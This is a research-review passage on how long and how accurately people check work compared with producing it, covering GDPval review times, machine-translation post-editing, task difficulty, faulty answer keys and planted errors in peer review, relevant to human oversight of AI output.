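Professional work can take days and seldom has an answer key, unlike logic problems and examination questions, which take minutes and do have one. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI report that professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review it, a time ratio of 3.7. The ratio was only 1.09 for the critics of examination answers in Wen and colleagues' study.

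### How OpenAI got the two times

GDPval tests AI models on work that people do mostly at a computer. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The time figures cover the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, five from each occupation. Each task has a request, an expert's deliverable, and usually some reference files. In one task, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a manual for handling reservations.

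OpenAI recruited more professionals from each occupation as graders. Each grader read the request and the files, ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables, and wrote down the reasons for the ranking. Some deliverables came from experts and some from AI models.

The people who wrote the tasks stated how long the work takes in real life. Other experts in the same occupation checked these figures and corrected errors, but nobody timed the work. The review times are more reliable because software recorded how long the graders took. OpenAI averaged only the times from each grader's first encounter with a task, since people get quicker once they know the material.

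### What the review time covers

Graders had to choose the better deliverable, not certify that either was correct. If two budgets contain the same wrong total, a grader can rank them sensibly without noticing the error. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time on average, so even their preferences are uncertain. Approving a budget before a client sees it could take much longer than 109 minutes, because somebody has to trace the figures back to the source files.

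In other ways, 109 minutes may be too high. Graders read at least two deliverables and wrote a justification, while a manager usually reads one and may only need to approve it. Graders were also new to each task, while the manager has often written the request. On the other hand, graders saw an expert's version, which makes it easier to notice what a model's version has left out, and a manager with a single draft doesn't have that help.

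### How long the work takes

The 404-minute figure is even less certain. An appendix table in the same paper gives the mean time for these 220 tasks as 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, which would raise the ratio to 5.2. The version Patwardhan and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, still contains both figures without explaining the difference. The table may average several experts' estimates for each task, while the 404 minutes may come only from the task writers' corrected reports, but that is a guess.

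According to the same table, the median task takes 5 hours and the longest takes 100, so a few very long tasks have a large effect on the mean. Suppose one task takes 30 hours to do and 5 to review, and another takes one hour to do and one to review. Dividing total doing time by total reviewing time gives a ratio of 5.2, although the ratios for the two tasks are 6 and 1. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of claims that AI saves time, recommends comparing averages this way because managers want to know how many hours they will save overall. The result can be a poor guide to any particular task.

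*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses new completion times for experts doing the same 220 tasks without AI. The median was 2.34 hours, less than half the median in OpenAI's table. Most of the paper describes these times as recorded, but one appendix calls them estimates, so some may not have been measured with a clock either.

They don't report a simple mean, but their other figures allow a rough comparison. Experts took an average of about 3.2 hours (191 minutes) on the tasks where a model acting as judge rated the work of another language model, GLM 5.2, as good as or better than the expert's. This average gives more weight to occupations that matter more to the economy. Dividing it by OpenAI's 109 minutes gives a time ratio of about 1.8. The ratio for all 220 tasks is probably higher, because models tend to lose on longer tasks. But experts who work faster may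 also review faster, and nobody timed these experts as reviewers.

The new records also split each expert's time into reading the brief, using the source files, doing the task and checking the result. A reviewer has to read the brief and the files too. The paper gives no averages for the four parts, but if that reading takes an hour for both people, OpenAI's figures leave 344 minutes for producing the deliverable and 49 for judging it, a ratio of 7. A manager who already knows the material could then save a larger share of the time by reviewing than GDPval's graders could. Experts also check their own work, so the time it takes to do a task includes some checking.

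### When trying a model first saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues used their times to estimate whether an expert should try an AI model before doing a task herself. She gets one deliverable from the model and reviews it. If it is good enough, she uses it. Otherwise, she does the task from scratch.

Let H be the time she needs to do the task, R the time she needs to review the deliverable, M the time the model takes, and *w* the share of deliverables that are good enough. She always spends M + R, and in a share 1 − *w* of cases she also spends H:

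expected time = M + R + (1 − *w*)H.

Trying the model saves time if this is less than H. Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives

*w* > (M + R) / H.

The models took less than five minutes, so M hardly matters. Without it, the threshold is R / H = 109 / 404, or 27%. This is 1 divided by the time ratio, so the quicker reviewing is relative to doing the work, the less reliable a model needs to be.

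For *w*, Patwardhan and colleagues used the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's deliverable to the expert's. Working through the formula for the four OpenAI models they tested reproduces the speeds they report:

| Model | Preferred to the expert (%) | Model time (min) | Review (min) | Expected redoing (min) | Total (min) | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
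| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 1.2 | 109 | 354 | 464 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 2.2 | 109 | 286 | 398 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2 | 2.5 | 109 | 262 | 373 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 4.5 | 109 | 246 | 360 | 1.12 |

GPT-4o is well below the threshold, so trying it first wastes an hour per task. o4-mini is just above it and saves six minutes.

These conclusions depend heavily on how long the work takes to do. If it took 569 minutes, the threshold would fall to 19%. If it took 191 minutes, the threshold would rise to 57%, and trying GPT-5 would therefore take more of an expert's time than it saved.

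The standard for a good deliverable matters as much. A manager doesn't usually reject a report because an expert with 14 years' experience would have written a better one. When OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the expert's, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, about 48% acceptable but weaker, and 23% better than the expert's. If the same proportions hold for all the GPT-5 deliverables that didn't win, about 82% of its deliverables were usable, and trying GPT-5 first would make the expert about 2.2 times as fast.

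Lijo puts limits on the possible speed-up for GPT-5 by varying the time it takes to fix a failed deliverable. The speed-up is 1.12 if every failure means starting again and 3.56 if failures take no time to fix. It cannot exceed 3.56 in this workflow because the expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing. OpenAI announced that models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but it counted only the time the models took.

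The formula underestimates the time spent redoing failed work because it multiplies the average failure rate by the average doing time, and GDPval's models did worse on longer tasks. Suppose half the tasks take 2 hours and the model succeeds on 60% of them, while the other half take 10 hours and it succeeds on 20%. The average doing time is 6 hours and the average failure rate is 60%, so the formula gives an expected redoing time of 3.6 hours per task. The actual figure is 4.4 hours, because most of the failures are on the long tasks.

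It is too pessimistic in another way, because someone often reviews the expert's work too. If every deliverable needs a review, no matter who made it, working alone takes H + R, and a failed attempt adds another H + R. The threshold then falls to R / (H + R), or 21%.

The conference poster for *GDPval* reports that a more recent model matched or beat experts in about 74% of comparisons. If all those deliverables are usable, the expected time falls to 214 minutes plus the few minutes the model takes. The expert spends about half of the 214 minutes reviewing, so further improvements in the model can remove only the other half.

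These are all calculations, and nobody timed experts going through the steps. The closest measurement comes from Zeinali and colleagues, who also had records of experts doing the tasks with help from Anthropic's Claude models. The recorded times included writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, a speed-up of 1.3 times. However, different people did the tasks with and without AI, and the estimated saving is imprecise. On tasks where GLM 5.2 matched the assisted experts, the 95% interval ran from 5% more time to 46% less.

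### The same translators timed both ways

Translation allows a fairer comparison, because the same person can translate one text and correct a machine's draft of another. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes such an experiment, in which professionals translated banking and finance texts from German into French or Italian. In one condition they had only a translation memory, a store of earlier translations that suggests wording for repeated passages. In the other they also had a machine translation to correct.

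The researchers discounted passages that the memory had already translated, so that a text full of repetition would not make a translator look fast. A text with 10% exact matches and 10% matches at the 90% level, for example, counted as 81% of its length. The speeds they measured convert to these times:

| | Translating 1,000 words (min) | Correcting 1,000 words (min) | Time ratio | Overall quality, translated | Overall quality, corrected |
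|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 103 | 64 | 1.60 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Italian | 133 | 121 | 1.09 | 4.75 | 4.88 |

The corrected drafts were about as good as the translations. Two experts scored four translations in each condition on six criteria, including grammar and style. Only cohesion (how well the sentences fit together) was worse, by a quarter of a point in both languages. Eight scores are too few to detect a small loss of quality.

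Both ratios are well below GDPval's 3.7, partly because correcting a draft includes fixing it as well as checking it. They are therefore more useful to someone who needs a finished text, but they understate how much faster checking alone is. The experiment doesn't show why correcting saved so much more time in French than in Italian. The machine's French may have been better, or the Italian translators may have rewritten more.

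Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2019, so drafts now need fewer corrections, but the time saved may not have grown as much. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had more than 30 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Czech. The translators made fewer changes to drafts from better systems, but the time they spent was not related to the system's quality in a simple way. This is probably because a translator has to read every sentence in both languages to find out whether it needs changing.

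### What the time ratio leaves out

A reviewer can always improve the time ratio by stopping sooner. Lijo models checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 40 minutes, a reviewer who spends 109 minutes finds 93% of errors, and one who spends half as long finds 74%. Halving the review time would double GDPval's ratio to 7.4, but the share of errors missed would rise from 7% to 26%. Real reviewers may not follow this curve. GDPval provides no way to test it, because OpenAI did not measure how many errors its graders missed.

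Missed errors can cancel the time saved by using AI. In an experiment with management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% got it right. At those rates, a hundred consultants using GPT-4 would save 1,150 minutes and make 24.5 more mistakes. If correcting a mistake takes more than 47 minutes (1,150 / 24.5), using GPT-4 takes more time overall. Lijo, who reanalyses the experiment, calls this threshold the break-even defect cost.

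Repairs can also happen after researchers stop timing. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measured how long experienced programmers took on real software tasks, with and without permission to use AI. Using METR's data, Lijo found that when programmers could use AI, they spent 14.9 minutes per task fixing their code after a colleague reviewed it, compared with 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study that stopped timing when the programmer first submitted the code would have missed these minutes.

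The harm done by rare serious mistakes is the hardest thing to include in the comparison, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves it out. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, a category that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If ties were catastrophic as often as losses, that is just under 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. If reviewers caught half of these, about nine catastrophic deliverables in every thousand would get through. Trying GPT-5 first saves 44 minutes per task by OpenAI's formula, so the saving would disappear if each of the nine took more than about 80 hours to put right. Unaided experts make serious mistakes too, but OpenAI didn't count those, so nobody can tell from GDPval how many of the nine would be additional.

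## How does the difficulty of the task change the measured gap?

GDPval's time ratio of 3.7 is an average over tasks that take up to 100 hours, so it doesn't show whether reviewing saves more time on hard tasks than on easy ones. Averaging also hides how difficulty affects accuracy. Two teams can measure very different gaps because one chose harder problems, even if people have the same advantage at checking in both experiments.

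### Floor and ceiling effects

A very easy test has a ceiling effect: nearly everyone scores close to 100%, so the scores can't show who is better. A very hard test has a floor effect, with nearly everyone close to the score they would get by guessing. Both effects can also hide a difference between two tasks, such as producing and checking answers.

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose that checking is always easier than producing by the same amount. A convenient way to express a constant amount is in odds. Someone who solves 95% of problems has odds of 19 to 1, and someone who solves half has odds of 1 to 1. An advantage of one logistic unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. If *p* is the share of problems a person can solve and *k* the share of answers she can judge from knowledge, then

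*k* / (1 − *k*) = e × *p* / (1 − *p*).

She tosses a coin over the remaining answers, and half of her guesses are right:

checking accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2.

When she solves half the problems, *k* is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%, and her verdicts are right 87% of the time. The same calculation for three sets of problems gives:

| Problems | Producing accuracy | Checking accuracy | Raw gap (points) | Gap corrected for guessing (points) |
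|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 4 | 3 |
| Medium | 50% | 87% | 37 | 23 |
| Hard | 5% | 56% | 51 | 7.5 |

The raw gap keeps growing as the problems get harder, but on the hard set about 44 of the 51 points come from guessing. After correcting for guessing, the gap peaks at 24.5 points, when people solve about 38% of the problems, and shrinks towards zero as the problems become very easy or very hard. A team that used only easy problems might therefore find almost no advantage to checking, while one that used hard problems without correcting for guessing might greatly overestimate it.

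Reporting the average difficulty of the problems doesn't solve this. On a test with equal numbers of the easy and hard problems, people would solve 50%, the same as on the medium set, but the corrected gap would be 5 points instead of 23.

In the model, difficulty affects producing and checking equally, which is unlikely to be true of all tasks. A problem can be hard because there are many answers to try, the solution has many steps, people lack the necessary knowledge, or nobody agrees on what a good answer is. Each kind of difficulty should affect the gap differently.

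### Many answers to try, but a quick test

For puzzles like sudoku, the gap should widen as the puzzles get harder. People solve fewer of the harder puzzles, but checking a solution takes the same short test every time, and checkers should score close to 100%.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, measured how hardness affects people solving such puzzles. In one task, people saw 20 cities and had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any route connecting them was within a length limit. This is easy when the limit is loose, because many routes meet it, or very tight, because plainly none do. The hardest puzzles have limits in between, where a random puzzle is about as likely to have a solution as not. Computers also tend to take the longest on these puzzles.

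On these hard puzzles, people's log-odds of a right answer fell by 2.1, enough to take someone from 95% correct to 70%. The drop was 1.6 in a logic puzzle and 1.3 in a packing puzzle. People also took longer over the hard puzzles in the two tasks that let them set their own pace.

The widening gap is still a prediction, because nobody in this experiment checked a route that someone else had proposed. The prediction is reasonable, since adding up the length of a given route takes the same work however rare such routes are. Franco and colleagues also found that, among puzzles with a solution, people did better when there were more solutions. Having more solutions makes it easier to find one but doesn't help someone who is checking a solution they were given.

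The prediction applies only when the answer is yes. Someone who claims that no route is short enough has no route to show the checker, who may have to search for one herself. A test of the gap should also ask solvers for the route. Franco and colleagues' participants only had to answer yes or no, so a lucky guess counted as a solution.

Asking for the best answer, rather than one that is good enough, can remove the quick test. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight packing puzzles, with two attempts at each. Each puzzle listed items with values and weights, and asked for the most valuable set within a weight limit. People found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, after working for almost three minutes on average. The screen displayed the total value and weight, so anyone could have checked in seconds whether a set was light enough and worth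 at least a given amount. Those totals didn't show whether a more valuable set existed.

Checking that no better set exists is far harder than checking that a set reaches a target value. The puzzles allowed an average of 1,381 different full knapsacks, and the average submission was worth 97.4% as much as the best one. Of the people who found the best set on their first attempt, 31.2% didn't find it on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that participants mostly did not know they had found it. This inference is slightly stronger than the figure supports, because the other 68.8% may have known, and some of the 31.2% may have forgotten their first choice. But pay rose with the value of the set, so anyone who knew and remembered the best set had no reason to submit another. For the same puzzle and answer, the gap could be very large if checkers judge whether the set reaches a target,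 and close to zero if they judge whether it is the best.

### Many steps, any of which may be wrong

One bad step can invalidate a proof, so a reader has to judge every step. A reader who wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will reject about 10% of sound five-step proofs and 45% of sound 30-step proofs (1 − 0.98³⁰). If she objects less readily, she will miss more real flaws. Checking and writing proofs should therefore both get less accurate as the proofs get longer. The gap should be large when a proof depends on one idea that is hard to find but short to state, like the argument about whether Linda is married, and small when a proof consists of many routine steps.

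Students are poor at finding some kinds of flaw even in short proofs. Sommerhoff, Ufer and Kollar (2016), in *Proof validation aspects and cognitive student prerequisites in undergraduate mathematics*, gave 66 university students four attempted proofs of a statement about whole numbers and told them that fellow students had written them. The students judged them as follows:

| Attempted proof | Correct verdicts |
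|---|---|
| Sound | 81.8% |
| Argues from examples | 86.4% |
| Contains an invalid step | 45.5% |
| Has a faulty overall structure | 22.7% |

The invalid step concludes that a³ + 3a² + 2a is always divisible by 3 because its coefficients, 1, 3 and 2, add up to a multiple of 3. The conclusion is true, but the rule is false. For example, the coefficients of a² + 2a also add up to 3, but its value is 8 when a is 2. Because the conclusion is true, students could not reject the proof by checking the conclusion alone. A faulty structure is probably even harder to notice because each line can look fine by itself. Sommerhoff and colleagues cite research showing that novices concentrate on individual steps, while experts skim a proof for its structure before they look at the details.

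The students got 59.1% of the verdicts right, but rejecting every proof would have scored 75%, since three of the four were flawed. The detection rate averaged 51.5% and the false alarm rate was 18.2%, which gives a d′ of about 0.9, compared with 1.6 or more for the people who graded school word problems. Some students spotted a flaw and still marked the proof as correct, so they may have disagreed with the researchers about how serious it was.

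Writing proofs and judging them seem to be related but separate skills. In *Proof comprehension, proof validation, & proof construction*, Neuhaus-Eckhardt, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 153 mathematics undergraduates on all three activities. The model that best fitted the scores had one skill for constructing proofs and another, highly related skill for understanding and validating them. *Undergraduate students' mathematical proof skills*, which covers 64 first-year students, identifies knowledge of the relevant concepts as crucial to both constructing and validating proofs. General problem-solving ability made no clear difference to validation among Sommerhoff and colleagues' 66 students. Students who don't understand the concepts will therefore probably struggle with both tasks, but others may be able to judge a proof they couldn't think of.

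Correlations like these don't measure the size of the gap, though. Healy and Hoyles (2000), in *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, give more direct evidence that people can judge proofs better than they write them. They surveyed high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds. The students' own proofs mostly argued from examples, although most of the students knew the limitations of such arguments.

A longer solution gives a checker more to read, but it may also contain more clues that something is wrong. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to questions from a test of critical thinking. Each answer consisted of step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion, in 42 to 150 words. Eight were right. The researchers planted errors in the other seven by changing the conclusion and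 leaving the reasoning intact. Their statistical model gives these rates, from which d′ follows:

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | 95% interval | Right answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 13% to 42% | 71.5% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 36% to 71% | 81.1% | 1.0 |
| Long | 30.7% | 17% to 49% | 79.5% | 0.3 |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be best, but they had only seven wrong answers across three lengths, or two or three per length. One conspicuous error among the medium answers could have produced the peak. The researchers also sorted existing answers by length instead of writing each answer at three lengths, so each length group covered different questions.

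The low detection rates are more striking than the peak. People accepted most of the wrong short and long answers, even though they could have caught the errors by noticing that the last line contradicted the reasoning above it. Some did complain of a switch at the end. Nobody answered the questions unaided, so the experiment doesn't measure a gap. Checkers who solved the questions themselves would have had no built-in advantage over people answering unaided, because on a yes-or-no question anyone who gets the wrong answer will agree with the wrong answer shown.

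### Missing expertise

If judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, people without that knowledge should do badly at both, and the corrected gap should be close to zero. The gap can be much larger when they can see the result for themselves, as the householder with the repaired boiler can.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on questions they were unlikely to know the answers to, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, both with and without AI, so the raw scores can be compared directly.

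In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and could change their answers. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right. People scored 55% on their own and 71% after the discussion. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers, so the 16-point improvement doesn't by itself show a benefit of checking.

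The participants had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. They chose the right option on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong (38%), and rejected its answer on only about 18% of those it had got right. In 20 of the 72 cases, however, the model had switched to arguing for the right option during the discussion. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its responses, worked out the answer from information the responses contained, or did both.

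Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the discussion. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall score (73% versus 69%) was not clearly higher.

The second study gave people much more time and let them use the internet. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each spent several weeks on 48 questions at $17.50 a question. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of research before deciding. Half of them received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have earned 36 marks out of 48 (75%). Both groups averaged about 35 marks (74% without the suggestions and 73% with them).

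Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. The accuracy gap between them and the freelancers is about one point or less. The researchers didn't assign people to this group at random, and with only ten people, the average could easily be off by eight points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Evidently, a non-expert who is good at research can manage questions that another non-expert finds hard.

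Doing research also made the freelancers more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer about contract law may contain several true statements, and a reader who confirms two or three of them may think she has confirmed the conclusion. A later group could earn an extra $15 for each right answer, but they scored about the same and also became more confident in the wrong answers.

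### No agreed standard

An experiment on essays or research plans has to score them against somebody's opinion. If experts disagree, even an excellent checker will often seem wrong. GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time. If experts judging a balanced set of answers as right or wrong agreed that often, a checker as good as the experts would score 71%, or 42% after correction for guessing. The measured gap should therefore shrink as disagreement grows, even if people's ability to judge stays the same.

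The standard can also change with the wording of the question. Healy and Hoyles' students favoured algebraic arguments when asked which would get the best mark. For their own use, they preferred non-algebraic arguments that they could evaluate and that explained why the statement was true. An experimenter who asked for the "best" argument could get either response from the same student. Even mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a proof is valid.

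### How plausible the wrong answers are

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared how more plausible wrong answers affected people and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Online workers and the models chose the right response from a list on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising a news article. For some tasks, the researchers made an easy list, with wrong options that were off topic, and a hard list, with options that were subtly wrong.

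GPT-4's accuracy at choosing a news summary fell from 100% to 19% when the list contained specially written hard options. The difficulty of writing a summary hadn't changed, so the choice of wrong options alone moved the model's measured gap by 81 points. People's accuracy stayed high on both lists. However, only two of the language tasks had specially written hard options, and the models tested are now out of date.

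West and colleagues also report that people chose better on tasks where human-written responses were better, and that the equivalent link was weaker for GPT-4. But the people who chose hadn't written any responses. To score human writing, workers rated reference answers that others had written earlier for the datasets. Confusing instructions would make both the reference answers and the choices worse, so the link could exist even if good writers were no better than other people at choosing.

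People did well on the hard lists of responses in West and colleagues' study, but badly at judging many of the wrong answers in Friedman and colleagues' study. This may be partly because only the lists let people compare the right response with wrong ones.

### Measuring a curve

Researchers should test problems that range from ones nearly everybody can solve to ones almost nobody can, and plot checking accuracy against producing accuracy. They should plot the detection rate, the false alarm rate, and the times spent producing and checking the same way. Adding harder questions is not enough alone. Wen and colleagues used harder questions, but their participants checked answers from models instead of from other people, so the results shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as those for the easier questions.

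One group of people should supply the scores used to sort the problems by difficulty, and a different group should supply the producing scores. If ten people try a problem that half the population can solve, there is a 17% chance that three or fewer will succeed, which makes the problem look much harder than it is. Using the same ten results for the producing score would then make people seem worse at producing answers than checking them, purely because of bad luck.

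Measuring the gap on the hardest problems takes the most data. In the logistic example, people gave the right verdict on 56% of answers to these problems. With 200 verdicts, the corrected score of 12.5% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, nearly twice the gap. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,500 verdicts, and more if the verdicts covered only a few problems.

Plotting the corrected scores for checking and producing as log odds would show whether the gap between them is the same at every level of difficulty. If it is, researchers can report it as a single number. Separate curves for puzzles with fewer solutions, proofs with more steps and increasingly plausible wrong answers would show which kinds of difficulty reduce the gap. For supervising AI, the most useful part of each curve covers problems that few people can solve, because an average over easier problems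 could look reassuring even if verdicts on the hardest ones were little better than chance.

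## How is the right answer established, and what does agreement between checkers show?

When few people can solve a problem, the experimenter may also struggle to tell which answers are right. The ground truth for a research proof, a clinical trial report or a set of consultants' slides usually comes from other people, who can be wrong for the same reasons as the participants.

| Source of ground truth | Who or what decides | How it can go wrong |
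|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The author of the problem, often with a reviewer | The author made a mistake, or the question has a second defensible answer |
| Planted errors | The experimenter, who altered sound work | The alteration does no harm, or the original had flaws of its own |
| Expert panel | Specialists who read the work | The specialists share a misconception, or apply different standards |
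| Machine-checked proof | A program that tests every logical step | The formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Later outcomes | Events, or other people's use of the work | Luck, long delays, and work that nobody follows up |

Machine-checked proofs are the most reliable of these, but only for the exact statement they prove. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts a line only if it follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The program doesn't check whether the statement matches the question. Someone who wants to prove that a sorting program works might state only that its output is in order, which is also true of a program that always returns an empty list. Checking a theorem by machine also doesn't show whether an ordinary written proof of it is sound. For example, the students who accepted a false rule for dividing by 3 were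 reading an unsound proof of a true statement.

Later outcomes are useful when nobody can judge the work directly. Greiffenhagen (2023) writes that publishing a mathematical argument is often only the first step, and that mathematicians come to accept a result if it stands the test of time and others use it. This takes years, and an error in a result that nobody uses may never be found. Outcomes also tend to exist only for work that somebody accepted. If a reviewer rejects a research plan and nobody tries the plan, nobody learns whether the rejection was a mistake, so the false alarm rate stays unknown.

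### What a faulty answer key does to the gap

Mistakes in the ground truth lower checking and producing scores by different amounts, so they can create an accuracy gap where there is none. Suppose people give the right verdict on 60% of answers, but 10% of the experimenter's right-or-wrong labels are wrong. A checker gets credit when she and the label are both right, and also when they are both wrong:

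0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58%.

Suppose people also solve 60% of the problems, and 10% of the answers in the key are wrong. Solvers who get those problems right lose the mark, and solvers who get them wrong will hardly ever make the same mistake as the key's author:

0.60 × 0.90 = 54%.

People were equally accurate at both tasks, yet the experiment shows a 4-point gap in favor of checking. If true accuracy were 90% for both, the same error rate would produce a gap of only 1 point (82% for checking and 81% for producing).

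Correcting for guessing can reverse the false gap. Someone who solves 60% of problems and checks by comparing answers should score 80% on a balanced set of answers, or 60% after correction. If 10% of the labels are wrong, her checking score falls to 74%, or 48% after correction. Her producing score falls only to 54%, so she seems 6 points worse at checking than at producing.

Whether errors in the key create a false gap depends on where the wrong answers come from. If the key is wrong for one problem in ten, the experimenter will label the key's wrong answers to those problems as right. If the experimenter made up the answers meant to be wrong, those will usually still be wrong, so only about 5% of the labels are faulty. The checking score is then 77%, and the corrected scores are both 54%, so there is no false gap. If the wrong answers come from earlier solvers, many of the supposed mistakes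 on those problems will be right answers that the key's author missed. About 8% of the labels are then faulty, and there is again a false gap, of almost 4 points in favor of producing.

Errors in the answer key are a particular worry with hard questions, because fewer people can notice them. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions intended to be difficult even for people who could search the web. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%, only 9 points above the score expected from guessing among the four options.

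Discounting mistakes that the experts later acknowledged raises their score from 65% to 74%. Some of the remaining 26% of answers will be mistakes that the experts didn't acknowledge, and others may be due to faulty keys or ambiguous questions, but the scores don't show how many of each there are. An expert also wrote the answer key, so the 65% partly measures how often one expert agrees with another.

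The error rate in an answer key can be much higher than 10%. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory, audited chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. Some of that research may itself be wrong, but if all the contradicted answers were wrong, a solver who answered 60% of the questions correctly would score about 43%.

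### Errors planted in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. The trials were about ways of organising clinical work, so that doctors from any specialty could follow them. The researchers disguised the reports and sent them to reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study.

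Schroter, Black and colleagues later analysed the same trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). They reported that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 of nine in the second and 3.0 of nine in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

Some reviewers found many more errors than others. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors reviewers found in the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4.

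Reviewers did much better at judging the papers as a whole. Schroter and colleagues considered all three bad enough to reject. Among untrained reviewers, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they found on average only 2.13 of its nine major errors. The detection rate therefore depends on whether one counts verdicts (76%) or errors (24%). An editor deciding whether to publish may need only the verdict, but an author who wants to repair the paper needs the list of errors, as does anyone checking whether the reviewers rejected it for good reasons.

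The trial could not measure a false alarm rate because none of the papers was sound, which makes the effect of training hard to interpret. Some reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others received a package to work through at home. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the home-study group found 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. In the workshop group, 84% recommended rejection, as did 92% of the home-study group. Trained reviewers may have become better at finding flaws or just more inclined to criticise, and including a few sound papers would have helped to show which. Their advantage in finding errors was no longer clear about six months after the training.

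The counts may miss some errors that reviewers would have found if they had kept looking. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, described another experiment with planted errors, in which none of the 300 reviewers found more than five of the eight. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who had been one of those reviewers, wrote to *Times Higher Education* in reply. She recalled that she had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted a fuller list, but that the journal never asked for one.

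Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some of their reviewers may also have stopped early. But reviewers who had found enough errors to reject a paper would presumably have recommended rejection, and those who did not recommend it found even fewer errors. For example, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting each paper noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with under 40% of the others. Stopping early therefore can't explain most of the errors missed by reviewers who did not recommend rejection.

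Researchers can't easily tell whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, because nobody has a complete list of the natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. That is lower than the rate for planted errors, but the two kinds of flaw aren't really comparable. A reporting deficiency is usually an omission, which a reviewer may notice without thinking it worth mentioning.

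Planting errors in real papers causes other problems. The three original reports probably had weaknesses already, and reviewers would have received no credit for pointing them out. Some reviewers discovered through literature searches that the papers came from published articles, and either assumed the work must be good or realised that somebody had corrupted it and looked harder.

### Labeling long proofs step by step

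Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* to test AI checkers on natural errors in very hard mathematics, so they needed people who could identify those errors. They collected 200 solutions that three language models had written to 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads. Human annotators judged each of the 1,860 steps, and their judgments serve as the ground truth.

The project employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could consult the official solution, the internet, mathematical software and language models. One person labeled each solution, which then went through three rounds of review. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours.

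The annotators had to mark a step as wrong if its calculation was wrong, if it didn't follow from earlier steps, or if it used a theorem whose conditions were not met. They also had to follow some rules for less obvious cases:

- A step that depends on an earlier mistake is wrong, even if its own reasoning is fine. If a solution gives 1 + 1 as 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong.
- If a proof overlooks a whole case, no particular step contains the mistake, so the annotator marks the last step as wrong.
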